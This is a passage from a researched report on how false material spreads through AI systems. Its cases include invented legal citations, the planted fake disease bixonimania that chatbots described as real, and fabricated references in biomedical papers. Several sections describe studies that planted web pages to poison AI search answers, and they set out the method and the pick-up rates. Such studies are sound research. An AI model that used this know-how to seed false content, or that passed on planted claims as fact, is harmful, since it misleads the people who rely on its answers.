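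That should help a human reader. A search for "Marriage of Twigg" ought to return the opinion and the press coverage of it, whereas a search for the Brazilian aardvark used to return mostly pages that treated it as real. A retrieval-augmented assistant may do less well, because it works from short passages. The opinion quotes Bonar's defence of Twigg at length, including the invented holding, the parallel citations and the date. The court says these details are fictitious only after another long quoted paragraph, about Teegarden. The Volokh Conspiracy reprints the same stretch of text, and Techdirt quotes the most misleading sentences. An assistant that retrieved only the quoted defence would have a description of a nonexistent case, with a California appeals court as its source. This is an inference from how such systems split up documents, and nobody appears to have published a test of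 it.

Legal databases have citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which list later decisions that mention a case and flag the case if a court has overruled it. The flag is attached to the case's own entry, and an invented case has no entry. A lawyer who looks up the citation finds either nothing or, with Twigg, a criminal case with a different name. These results warn only people who look up the citation. There appears to be no public account of whether the main research services also mark the false citation where it appears in other documents.

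AI research tools built by legal publishers can produce false authorities too. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a lawyer in a federal case in California who said in 2025 that they had used Lexis+ AI, and stressed that its maker had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". In an Israeli class action, a lawyer blamed an AI-enabled legal database for at least eight citations that were fictitious or irrelevant. One of the decisions was real but had been overturned, and it was included in the filing even though it was clearly marked as overturned.

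False cases that nobody has exposed are the greater danger. Twigg stayed in the signed order for about a year before a new lawyer looked it up, and he did so only because his client had lost and appealed. In litigation, an opponent has a reason to check citations, a safeguard mostly missing from medical publishing, which has its own references to studies nobody wrote. That safeguard failed here at the trial stage, and many family court orders are never appealed.

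### How many cases, and which rules

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled the French researcher Damien Charlotin in November. His database held 116 cases in late May 2025 and 168 in early July, according to *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* (Willison, 2025). Soon after the *Campos* ruling it held 1,174, about 750 of them from American courts, according to Hiltzik. Its latest dated total is 1,502, as of 29 May 2026.

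The ninefold growth since July 2025 partly reflects more alert judges and more people reporting cases to Charlotin, so lawyers and litigants did not necessarily make nine times as many mistakes. He includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries concern people without a lawyer. The total excludes false citations that no judge noticed, and Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told Hiltzik that there may be thousands of them. It also combines cases where somebody admitted using a chatbot with cases where the judge only inferred it, so it is a poor guide to how often AI is the root source.

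California's existing rules fit the dog case badly because they depend on who used AI. Since September 2025, Standard 10.80 of the state's Standards of Judicial Administration has advised judges who use generative AI in deciding cases to verify its output, including material that others prepare for them. Mixon read this as covering an order that a lawyer drafts for a judge to sign. The Court of Appeal read it more narrowly in a footnote added on 13 March 2026, the day his article appeared, saying that on its face the standard seems to apply only when judges or their staff use AI themselves. The court's reading seems more natural, and it leaves out the commissioner, who is not known to have used AI. The court also called checking lawyers' proposed orders "equally important" and recommended that the state's Judicial Council consider rules for them. SB 574, a bill pending in March, would require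 lawyers to verify AI output.

The San Diego court told Figueroa that it has manual tools for checking citations, but in routine matters it often relies on what lawyers submit unless there is "a red flag or objection". Neither arose with Twigg. Its citation gave a volume, a page and a court, and both sides' lawyers had put it in writing.

Florida's new certification rule applies no matter who used AI, because the signer vouches for every authority cited, whether it came from a chatbot, a blog or a judge. If California had had such a rule in 2024, Bonar would have had to certify Twigg in her appeal papers. If the rule also covered proposed orders, Torres's lawyer would have had to certify the false case too, before it became part of a court's ruling. The certificate would still not have bound the commissioner, and in *H. C. v. Contreras* the judge had already been told.

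## An invented eye disease that chatbots described as real

The inventors of bixonimania, an eye condition that doesn't exist, have explained what they did and why, whereas nobody has traced the inventor of *Marriage of Twigg*. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, was teaching students where chatbots get their information and wanted an example that left "breadcrumbs throughout the whole system". In early 2024 her team published material about the condition. Within weeks leading chatbots were describing it as real, and a medical journal later published a paper that cited the team's material.

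Unlike the legal cases, this one has a root source with a known date and an author who has admitted to it. How the claim got from that source into the chatbots' answers is less certain, because the experiment had no control condition. Two studies published in 2026 partly fill that gap.

### The planted papers

The team published two blog posts on Medium in March 2024, then posted two papers on a preprint server, a site where scientists share studies before peer review. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on Preprints.org on 6 May and describes a trial in which four weeks of exposure to blue light turned people's eyelids pink. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

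The two papers contain many signs that they are fake. The methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The listed funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The participants have Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, but the scale dermatologists use runs from I to VI. The "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which covers green to red. At least one of the papers contains a statement that all of it was made up.

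The abstract of the May paper is much more convincing than the rest. It has fifty "participants", two p-values and a call for further research, and it doesn't contain the phrase "made-up". It does include impossible skin types and wavelengths, but a reader needs some knowledge of dermatology or physics to notice the errors. An assistant that retrieved only the abstract would have missed the jokes about the funders, which come at the end.

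Three of the nine entries in the paper's reference list have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease. These fabricated references make a newly invented disease look like one that several research groups had already studied.

It is not known whether AI helped write the fake papers. The May paper credits the writing to its invented authors and mentions no chatbot. Phrases such as "a captivating subject of study within the realm of dermatology" resemble the chatbot prose of the time, but a person parodying a bad paper might write the same way. The answer matters less here than for the Pennsylvania blog post, because a person chose to invent the disease, so the original error was human even if a model wrote the text.

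### What the answers of April 2024 show

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Smithsonian magazine took these answers from Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature, which made the experiment widely known in April 2026.

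The May preprint can't have caused any of these answers, because it did not yet exist. The chatbots can only have drawn on the blog posts and the earlier preprint, or had no source at all. A chatbot asked "What is bixonimania?" may treat the disease as real and make up a description. Copilot's "intriguing" and "relatively rare" would fit almost any obscure illness, so they are much weaker evidence of copying than the ten consecutive words that Google's summary shared with Paxton's post.

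Some questions asked about discoloured eyelids caused by blue light without using the name, and the answers still pointed to bixonimania. This is better evidence that the chatbots got the disease from a source, because a model that made up a disease would be very unlikely to choose the same name. But the questions mentioned blue light, which was part of the invention, so they show less about what chatbots would have told a patient who described only sore, pink eyelids.

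A chatbot can pick up a planted page by retrieval, when it finds the page during a search, or by training, when the model has already learned from the page. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment with training in mind, but the timing suggests that at least the early answers came from retrieval. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot in use in April would rarely have learned anything published in March. Copilot also used Microsoft's Bing search engine. Answers given a year or more later could have come from either route. Outsiders can seldom check the training data to find out which, and a Lancet Digital Health commentary, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *Large language models and misinformation*, notes the difficulty that arises when developers don't disclose that data.

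Two simple additions would have made the experiment more informative. The team could have invented a second disease, published nothing about it and asked the same chatbots the same questions, which would have shown how often they made up a description unaided. Asking each question with web search on and then off would have helped to show whether the chatbots got the claim from retrieval or from training. The published answers show that three companies' products repeated the claim, but not how often they did so.

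### A citation in a medical journal

The claim then reached Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. Three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the preprints there as legitimate sources, according to the nursing site Nurse.org's *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. The journal, institute and number of authors match those of *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 hospital patients with dark circles around their eyes.

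An invented paper on this subject was likely to go unnoticed. Banchhor and colleagues contrast roughly 100 indexed articles on the condition with 150 million search results on treating dark circles. The web was full of advice, but anyone who needed a scholarly source faced something close to a data void.

According to Smithsonian magazine, scientists who cited the preprints can't have read them. That is probably right, although a hurried author who read only the May abstract would have missed the plainest warnings. Alternatively, an AI assistant may have suggested the reference, but there is no public evidence either way. The difference matters because a suggestion from an assistant would mean that a chatbot's repetition had become a published source, while a careless search by a person would be ordinary citogenesis.

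Medical training only partly protects doctors from believing in a made-up disease with a plausible name. Yamashita (2026) reported on the Japanese site ITmedia NEWS that, in a study at Lille University Hospital in France, 44% of junior doctors trusted the AI-generated name of a nonexistent disease.

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, about 16 months after publishing it. Until then, a reader who looked up bixonimania could have found preprints and a peer-reviewed article that cited them. These would have looked like a discovery that other doctors had accepted, although all of them went back to one team in Sweden. That team had invented the disease, so the 250 patients were not evidence for it.

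The evidence for this case firmly establishes two links of the loop, publication and repetition. Drafting by AI is possible but unproven. The return link is undocumented because no saved answer shows an assistant relying on the Cureus paper as evidence that the disease was real.

### After the hoax became news

On 10 April 2026, Preprints.org withdrew the May paper (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), which had been online for 23 months. The withdrawal notice gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason and doesn't mention an experiment. The server has also taken down the earlier preprint.

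By then the search results had changed from pages that treated the disease as real to pages that exposed the deception. Bixonimania has a Wikipedia entry, and magazines, health organisations and nursing sites have explained the hoax. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes the invented authors and funders. An assistant that retrieves these pages should describe bixonimania as a hoax, though nobody appears to have retested this systematically.

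A correct answer today would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots have become more sceptical. An assistant could be repeating the correction uncritically, as it once repeated the claim. Models trained on text from after April 2026 may also have learned the name as a famous example of AI error. To repeat the test, researchers would need to invent a disease that nobody had written about. It is also unclear how chatbots respond when someone describes the symptoms without the name, since that search might not find any of the coverage.

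Several articles agree about what the chatbots wrote, but they rely on a single investigation by Nature. Smithsonian magazine credits Nature for the chatbots' answers, and Nurse.org quotes an expert from the same report. Other parts of the story have independent support. The preprint's text and dates are public, and Osmanovic Thunström described her purpose in a Scientific American podcast.

### A planted concept with a baseline

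In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a similar test that included the missing baseline. They used ten AI search tools, four built mainly for the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six for the Chinese-language web. One of their topics was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary technique for spacecraft fuel tanks. Before publishing anything, they asked all ten tools about it and searched the web. No more than 5% of the tools made even one specific factual claim about it, which with ten tools means none did. The tools were therefore unlikely to have made up later claims about the protocol unaided.

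The team then published articles containing distinctive false details, such as a precise percentage and the name of a nonexistent institute, so that they could recognise their own text in an answer. They asked the ten tools the same questions every day for a week in April 2026. Eight cited a planted page, including all four English-web tools. These citations are good evidence of retrieval, since the pages were only a few days old and there had been no time to train a new model on them.

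The table covers the English-web tools and the invented concept. It counts only responses from the day each tool first cited a planted page, so the percentages are higher than they would be for the whole week.

| Tool | Responses counted | Cited a planted page | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 (94%) | 17 (53%) |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 (37%) | 0 |
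| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 (10%) |

Perplexity linked to the planted pages in over a third of its answers but reproduced none of the details the team was tracking (last two columns). A link in the list of sources doesn't mean that the answer relied on the page. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether an answer endorsed the concept, so an answer that cited a page to cast doubt on it would count the same as one that presented it as true.

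The tools picked up the two other planted topics much less often. One was an opinion, backed by invented statistics, on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. People had already written a lot about that question, and Perplexity was the only one of the four English-web tools to cite the team's articles on it. None of the four cited the articles about the other topic, an invented computer keyboard. Across all ten tools and three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited a planted page, and 7.5% contained a planted detail.

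A follow-up suggests that everyday inventions can get through as well as abstract, scientific-sounding ones. The team invented ten more harmless topics, including a toy, a television programme and a bookshop, and nine of them appeared in answers from at least one tool within a week. The exception was a storage box whose name the tools apparently misread. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted article and 28.8% contained a planted detail. The opinion topic may have failed because it had real competition, but Liu and colleagues are cautious about this because their topics differed in several ways at once. Competition also can't explain why the keyboard failed and the toy didn't.

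In another experiment, the team invented six products and published between one and twenty articles about each. The product with one article received 24 citations across the ten tools, and the product with twenty received 128, although all twenty articles repeated the same team's invention and so weren't independent corroboration. The products differed and the team published about them at different times, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra articles caused the extra citations. Citations also rose only about fivefold for twenty times as many articles.

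The team deleted its original articles after eleven days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing the deleted pages about the invented concept up to four days later, when the daily questions ended. The test was too short to show how long a withdrawn medical preprint might keep appearing in an assistant's answers.

Unlike the bixonimania papers, these articles are known to have involved AI. The researchers drafted them with ChatGPT and edited them by hand, so when ChatGPT's search tool cited one, it was citing text that ChatGPT had helped write. The false claims still came from the researchers, who told the model what to make up. Even so, of these cases, this one shows most clearly that AI-written text can be drafted, published and repeated within a week. Nobody published the resulting answers and tested whether an assistant would cite them, so this case, too, does not show a complete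 loop.

### One page is often enough

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi published a single page on each of 56 topics that had little reliable material, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Content from these pages or a link to it appeared in 31% of cases, almost always as a cited source. The rate was 42.3% for sites that search engines could find more easily.

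Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also checked for warnings. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page flagged the material as doubtful. Sceptical questions helped only slightly, so a patient who asks "Is this really a disease?" may be little better protected than one who asks what the disease is. The study found no large difference between assistants. It could rule out effects big enough to halve the odds of success, but not smaller ones.

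Thomas Germain's hot-dog-eating hoax worked even faster. According to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Google and ChatGPT repeated his claim within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude did not. The article adds that hardly anyone would ever search for the subject.

Neither Germain's page nor the Fudan articles concerned medicine. Liu and colleagues excluded health advice on ethical grounds, so applying their results to medical questions is extrapolation. Assistants may be more careful about illnesses than about products such as keyboards, but medical writing has a familiar professional form that is easy to imitate.

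### False claims in a doctor's format

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York and elsewhere tested the effect of that form in a study for The Lancet Digital Health. They gave the models text containing a false medical claim, rather than publishing false pages, and checked whether the models accepted it or passed it on. This isolates the last step in a retrieval system, when the model responds to a passage it already has.

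*Large study tests how AI large language models handle health misinformation*, on the diabetes site Diabetes.co.uk, describes three kinds of test material. The researchers took real discharge summaries, the notes hospitals write when patients leave, from an intensive care database and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. They also collected common health myths from Reddit and used 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written and checked.

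Models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% of the time when it appeared in a discharge summary, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. They were more sceptical of the Reddit myths. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for how medical wording protects a false claim, because people judge the claim by its wording. Omar's results suggest that models make a similar mistake.

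The comparison with Reddit probably overstates the effect of format. Popular myths have often been debunked, and a model may have read the rebuttals in training, but no rebuttal existed for a recommendation that the researchers had just inserted into a patient's notes. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects both professional style and novelty. Bixonimania had both advantages, since it was newly invented and presented in a professional style.

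The researchers came closer to separating style from content by presenting claims with different kinds of faulty argument. Most of these made the models less likely to accept a false claim, perhaps because bad reasoning is a warning sign. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that two kinds made acceptance more likely: appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments, which claim that a small step leads to disaster. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions. The result for appeals to authority is the most relevant here, because a page with an author, an institution and a clinical trial makes that appeal by its form, even when the institution is fictional, such as the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

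Accounts of the study's size differ. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* gives 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives more than three million queries and 20 models. Open Source For You also reports 20 models but only "more than one million" prompts, while the Diabetes.co.uk article reports nine models and over a million prompts. The scholarly summary is the safer guide, and the percentages above come from a news report that gives the same number of models. Readers who rely on summaries of research, as AI assistants often do, can end up with several versions of one study.

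Omar's study didn't test search. The model was given the false recommendation directly in a patient's notes, whereas a search tool must select a false web page over others before a model can read it. The result can't be multiplied by the Fudan or Abu Dhabi figures to estimate how often a patient would receive false advice, because the models, questions and definitions of success all differ. Together, though, the studies make it easier to believe that chatbots described bixonimania as real. They found that search tools picked up planted pages within days and that language models often accepted false medical claims that looked professional.

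Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that Girish Nadkarni, one of Omar's co-authors, wants "built-in safeguards that check medical claims before they are presented as fact". These would help with recommendations that contradict established treatment. A new disease is harder to check, because there would be little to compare it with except the pages that announced it. A checker would need to establish who had published those pages and whether any of them was independent.

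### The objection to planting false medical papers

The strongest ethical argument against the experiment is that its subjects never agreed to take part. People who asked chatbots about sore eyes may have received a false answer, and the Indian researchers had a paper retracted. Itchy eyes and pink eyelids are signs of real conditions, including allergies and infections, so even a harmless-sounding invented disease could delay treatment, though no source records a case of this.

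In its defence, the team chose a mild condition and filled the papers with jokes. Somebody selling a worthless cure would have found the same weakness without taking such care. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not involved, told Nature that the experiment was "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates". She was concerned that the scientific system had failed to filter out the papers.

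The jokes, however, protected only people who read the papers closely. An assistant describes the disease without mentioning the acknowledgments, so a user has no reason to suspect that the original is a parody. The May preprint also stated, as part of the joke, that an ethics board had approved the trial and that the participants had consented, which is what a careful reader would look for as reassurance.

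Liu and colleagues took more precautions. They avoided medical topics, committed to deleting their posts within four weeks of each phase and monitored whether anyone else repeated them. They reported their findings to all ten companies. The providers of ChatGPT, Google AI and four other services acknowledged the report and said they would consider its recommendations in future development. In a separate test, the researchers paid a commercial service to publish 13 posts about an invented imaging method, but they could only ask for those posts to be removed.

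Omar's approach avoids deceiving the public, and a researcher could extend it by placing false papers in a private document collection that only a test assistant can search. That would allow proper controls and spare real patients, but it would not have shown that authors, reviewers and editors at Cureus would all let a fake source through. Still, the team had learned by April 2024 that chatbots would repeat the claim, so it did not need two years to find that out. It could have withdrawn the first preprint then and never posted the second, which went online more than six months before the Cureus article.

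## Medical papers that cite studies no one wrote

Some medical papers cite studies that nobody wrote, unlike the Cureus paper on dark circles, which cited existing preprints about a disease that did not exist. On 7 May 2026 The Lancet published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, who had checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. Topaz began looking after an AI tool he was using to polish his own paper inserted a false citation. The citation got past several layers of review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

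In the same year, a test of OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for doctors, found no confirmed fabrication among the assistant's 4,979 references. The test covered the papers the assistant cited, while Topaz's team looked at the references inside papers. The two results are compatible because an assistant can cite a real paper whose own sources don't exist.

### How the audit worked

PubMed Central is a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. The team took the archive's open-access papers from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, which came to 2,471,758 papers and about 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The archive stores papers as structured files, so a program can read each reference without having to pick it out of a page of print. The check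 then had four steps:

1. Keep the references that carry a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each paper it lists. About 77% had one.
2. Fetch the record for that number and compare it with the title and other details printed in the citing paper.
3. Filter out mismatches that come from formatting, such as a shortened title, with some help from a language model.
4. Search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large catalogues, Crossref and OpenAlex. If the title turned up, the team counted a wrong identifier. If it turned up nowhere, they counted a fabricated reference.

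A citation to a nonexistent paper can include a working DOI, a permanent link to a publication. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health and found that 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. The model gave DOIs for 33 of the fabricated citations, and 21 of those links worked but led to unrelated articles. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested that publishers' software may also attach the DOI of the nearest match to a reference that has none.

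The method therefore misses any fabricated reference without an identifier, and 28.5 million references had none. Its precision was 91%, so about nine in every hundred references it called fabricated were not. The team didn't measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the system catches. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the approach on 500 records but that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

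False alarms matter a great deal when fabrications are this rare. Topaz's team found one per 24,000 references checked, and a program that wrongly flagged one real reference in 24,000 would have produced the same total from a literature with no fabrications. False alarms greatly inflated the first count in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). Its first version reported that 17% of the references in a set of surveys of AI research were phantoms, but a later check against the source files of 50 surveys lowered the figure to about 0.14%. Topaz's team used human checks to guard against this, and the 91% precision is good evidence that most of its 4,046 cases are real.

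### Rates per paper and rates per reference

In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and to one in 277 among papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026, about ten times the 2023 level.

The "12-fold" rise in many headlines refers to a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from 4.0 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). This is a 12.8-fold increase to the end of 2025 and a 14.2-fold increase to early 2026. It is steeper than the rise in affected papers because the average number of fabrications per affected paper also rose, from 1.1 in 2023 to about 1.6 in early 2026. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had one or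 two fabricated references and 246 had at least three.

Papers in the audit had about 39 checked references each, so 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers is roughly one fabricated reference in 6,900. Neither of the earlier figures measures this rate per reference.

Review articles, which summarise other people's research, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6. These rates probably count papers with at least one fabricated reference. The whole audit found 11.4 such papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and because reviews were the minority, the two rates could average 11.4 but hardly 16.4. If so, the gap doesn't show that review writers are more careless with each reference, since a longer list gives more chances for a false entry. In Lin's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), an interview for a Chinese newspaper, Topaz gave long lists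 as one reason for the gap and said the other was that researchers turn to AI most often for summarising a large literature.

### Why AI is suspected

The letter does not establish what caused the rise. Topaz's team gives three possible sources of fabricated references: unchecked language model output, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent papers. One pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria, a pattern the team associates with paper mills. Changes in which journals the archive includes may also have raised the rate.

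The fabricated citations' style is part of the case that AI produced them. They are correctly formatted, fit the paper's subject and name real researchers, as chatbots' inventions often do. Earlier studies cited in the letter found that language models fabricated 30% to 69% of the references they produced in biomedical tests. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research integrity, offer another argument for AI as the source. They write in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that they know of no reports of people making up citations of this kind, though people can.

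Timing is weaker evidence. The steep rise began in mid-2024, and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the timing fits tools that became common towards the end of 2023 better than ChatGPT's release a year earlier. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same turning point and suggested another explanation for the delay, that chatbots had by then gained search functions and research assistants that collect citations automatically.

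Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references from four collections by title rather than by identifier, and measured the share that matched nothing. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure journals, and that share was fairly stable until late 2022. They treated the excess after that as fabricated by AI. By August 2025 this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science and law papers. On arXiv, where scientists post preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more references counted as fabricated.

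Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years. They checked only a 10% random sample of the archive's recent papers and presumably scaled up. Unlike Topaz's team, they counted references without identifiers, which probably explains part of the gap. Their figure would also be too high if anything other than fabrication had made references harder to match since 2022. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and note that neither can show that AI produced any individual citation. Topaz's own false citation certainly came from an AI, but an editor stopped it.

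### An assistant whose references all existed

OpenEvidence answers clinical questions by searching a curated set of published sources. Its maker reports that about 400,000 American doctors consult it daily, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies of the tool. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references but found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were to recent papers in high-impact journals.

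General chatbots sometimes cite medical studies that don't exist. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence returned some fabricated citations. A test in cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, found none in lists of up to ten references. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 produced ten fabricated citations, all after the eleventh reference. A tool that copies references from a database has little opportunity to invent them, but one that must fill a long list may run out of search results and invent the rest.

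Lotan and colleagues checked whether the papers cited in AI assistants' answers exist. Topaz's team went a step further back and checked whether the references inside papers exist, in the literature that such assistants draw on.

One paper in the audit, published in an open-access cancer journal in 2025, dealt with ways of joining the ureters to the bowel after surgery. Of its 30 checked references, 18 were fabricated and credited to real urologists. Suppose a surgeon asks an AI assistant which technique leaks least, and the assistant cites this paper. The link works, the journal is real and the paper contains the cited sentence. The surgeon would have to look up the paper's own references to discover that a study behind the sentence doesn't exist. Nobody has reported an assistant citing this paper, but a check that stops at the cited paper wouldn't keep it out of an answer.

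The OpenEvidence result is also weak evidence that the assistant's references are less often fabricated than those in the literature. A random sample of 4,979 checked references from papers of early 2026 would contain fewer than one fabricated reference on average, so finding none is no surprise.

A real reference may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the assistant's clinical claims, and the review of 11 studies lists interpretive errors despite accurate citations as one of the tool's limitations.

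### What an 11% chance means

OpenEvidence gave about 33 citations per answer. Suppose an answer cites 33 papers drawn at random from papers like those of early 2026, when one in 277 had a fabricated reference. The chance that none of the 33 has one is (276/277)^33, or about 89%, which leaves about an 11% chance that at least one does.

The 33 papers contain some 1,700 references between them, and an answer uses only a few sentences from each paper, so the chance that a fabricated reference affects the answer is far below 11%. If the answer takes one sentence from each paper, and each sentence rests on one reference, the chance that any of those 33 references is fabricated is about 0.5%.

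| Basis for the estimate | At least one cited paper contains a fabricated reference | A fabricated reference supports one of 33 borrowed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team, 2023 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Topaz's team, early 2026 | 11% | 0.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 49% | 8.5% |

The last row uses the low end of Zhao and colleagues' estimate that the share of papers with at least one such reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The large gap between the bottom two rows means that 11% is a rough figure, and it is probably too low because Topaz's method misses so many references.

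A sentence with a fabricated reference may still be true. Topaz told CBS News that an author may write down a fact and then ask an AI for a citation for it. The fact could be common knowledge among specialists. Hosseini and Resnik distinguish citations that give background from those that function as data. An invented study can change the conclusion of a systematic review, which pools the results of earlier studies, but usually not that of a laboratory paper that cites it in the opening paragraph.

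The papers an assistant cites are not a random sample. Zhao and colleagues found markedly lower rates of fabricated references in the top tenth of journals by impact, so a tool that favours those journals should encounter fewer of them, but a preference for recent papers increases its exposure. An assistant that reads only abstracts is less exposed, since abstracts mostly report a paper's own findings and seldom contain references.

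Current tools aren't accurate enough to automate the second-step check. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, 33 of which they had confirmed by hand as problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the problematic ones. If RefChecker made mistakes at the same rate on the 1,700 references behind one answer, it would raise more than 800 false alarms. That number is only a rough indication, because the test references came from just three documents. Publishers could check references better, because they would check each one only once, before publication, and could ask the author about it.

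### Retracted papers

Readers usually get no warning that a reference is fabricated. At the time of the audit by Topaz's team, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

Editors disagree about how journals should respond to fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argued in a commentary on the audit that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz prefers retraction only when the false references are central to the conclusions, and correction for the rest. His view seems more proportionate for a paper with one stray citation, but a correction that only deletes the reference leaves the claim it was cited for without support.

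Retraction protects an AI assistant's users only if the assistant takes it into account. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Medical University of Graz of nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles, 13 of them medical. The researchers chose the ten most cited retracted articles and the five most recently retracted as of May 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each article. Without naming the article, they first asked for an overview of its subject and for relevant papers on that subject. They then asked for a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted, and why.

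| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three lowest-scoring tools are sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some such tools rely on their own databases, which aren't regularly updated from PubMed or publishers' notices. The tools also gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers repeated a question, the score for Consensus's answer changed about a quarter of the time. OpenEvidence, which they analysed separately because it covers only health care, did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles.

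The overview column overstates how well some tools did, because leaving an article out counted as correct whether the tool had recognised the retraction or never found the paper. The scoring was strict in other respects, and a tool that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" got no credit. ChatGPT may also have had an advantage, since the researchers used ChatGPT 4 to write the keywords for their questions. They ran the trial between June and September 2025, so later or paid versions may do better. But a retraction is a dated, searchable public notice, and assistants that missed it are unlikely to detect an unmarked false reference in a paper's bibliography.

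### Spread into reviews and guidelines

Fabricated references usually survive the checks between a first draft and journal publication. Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

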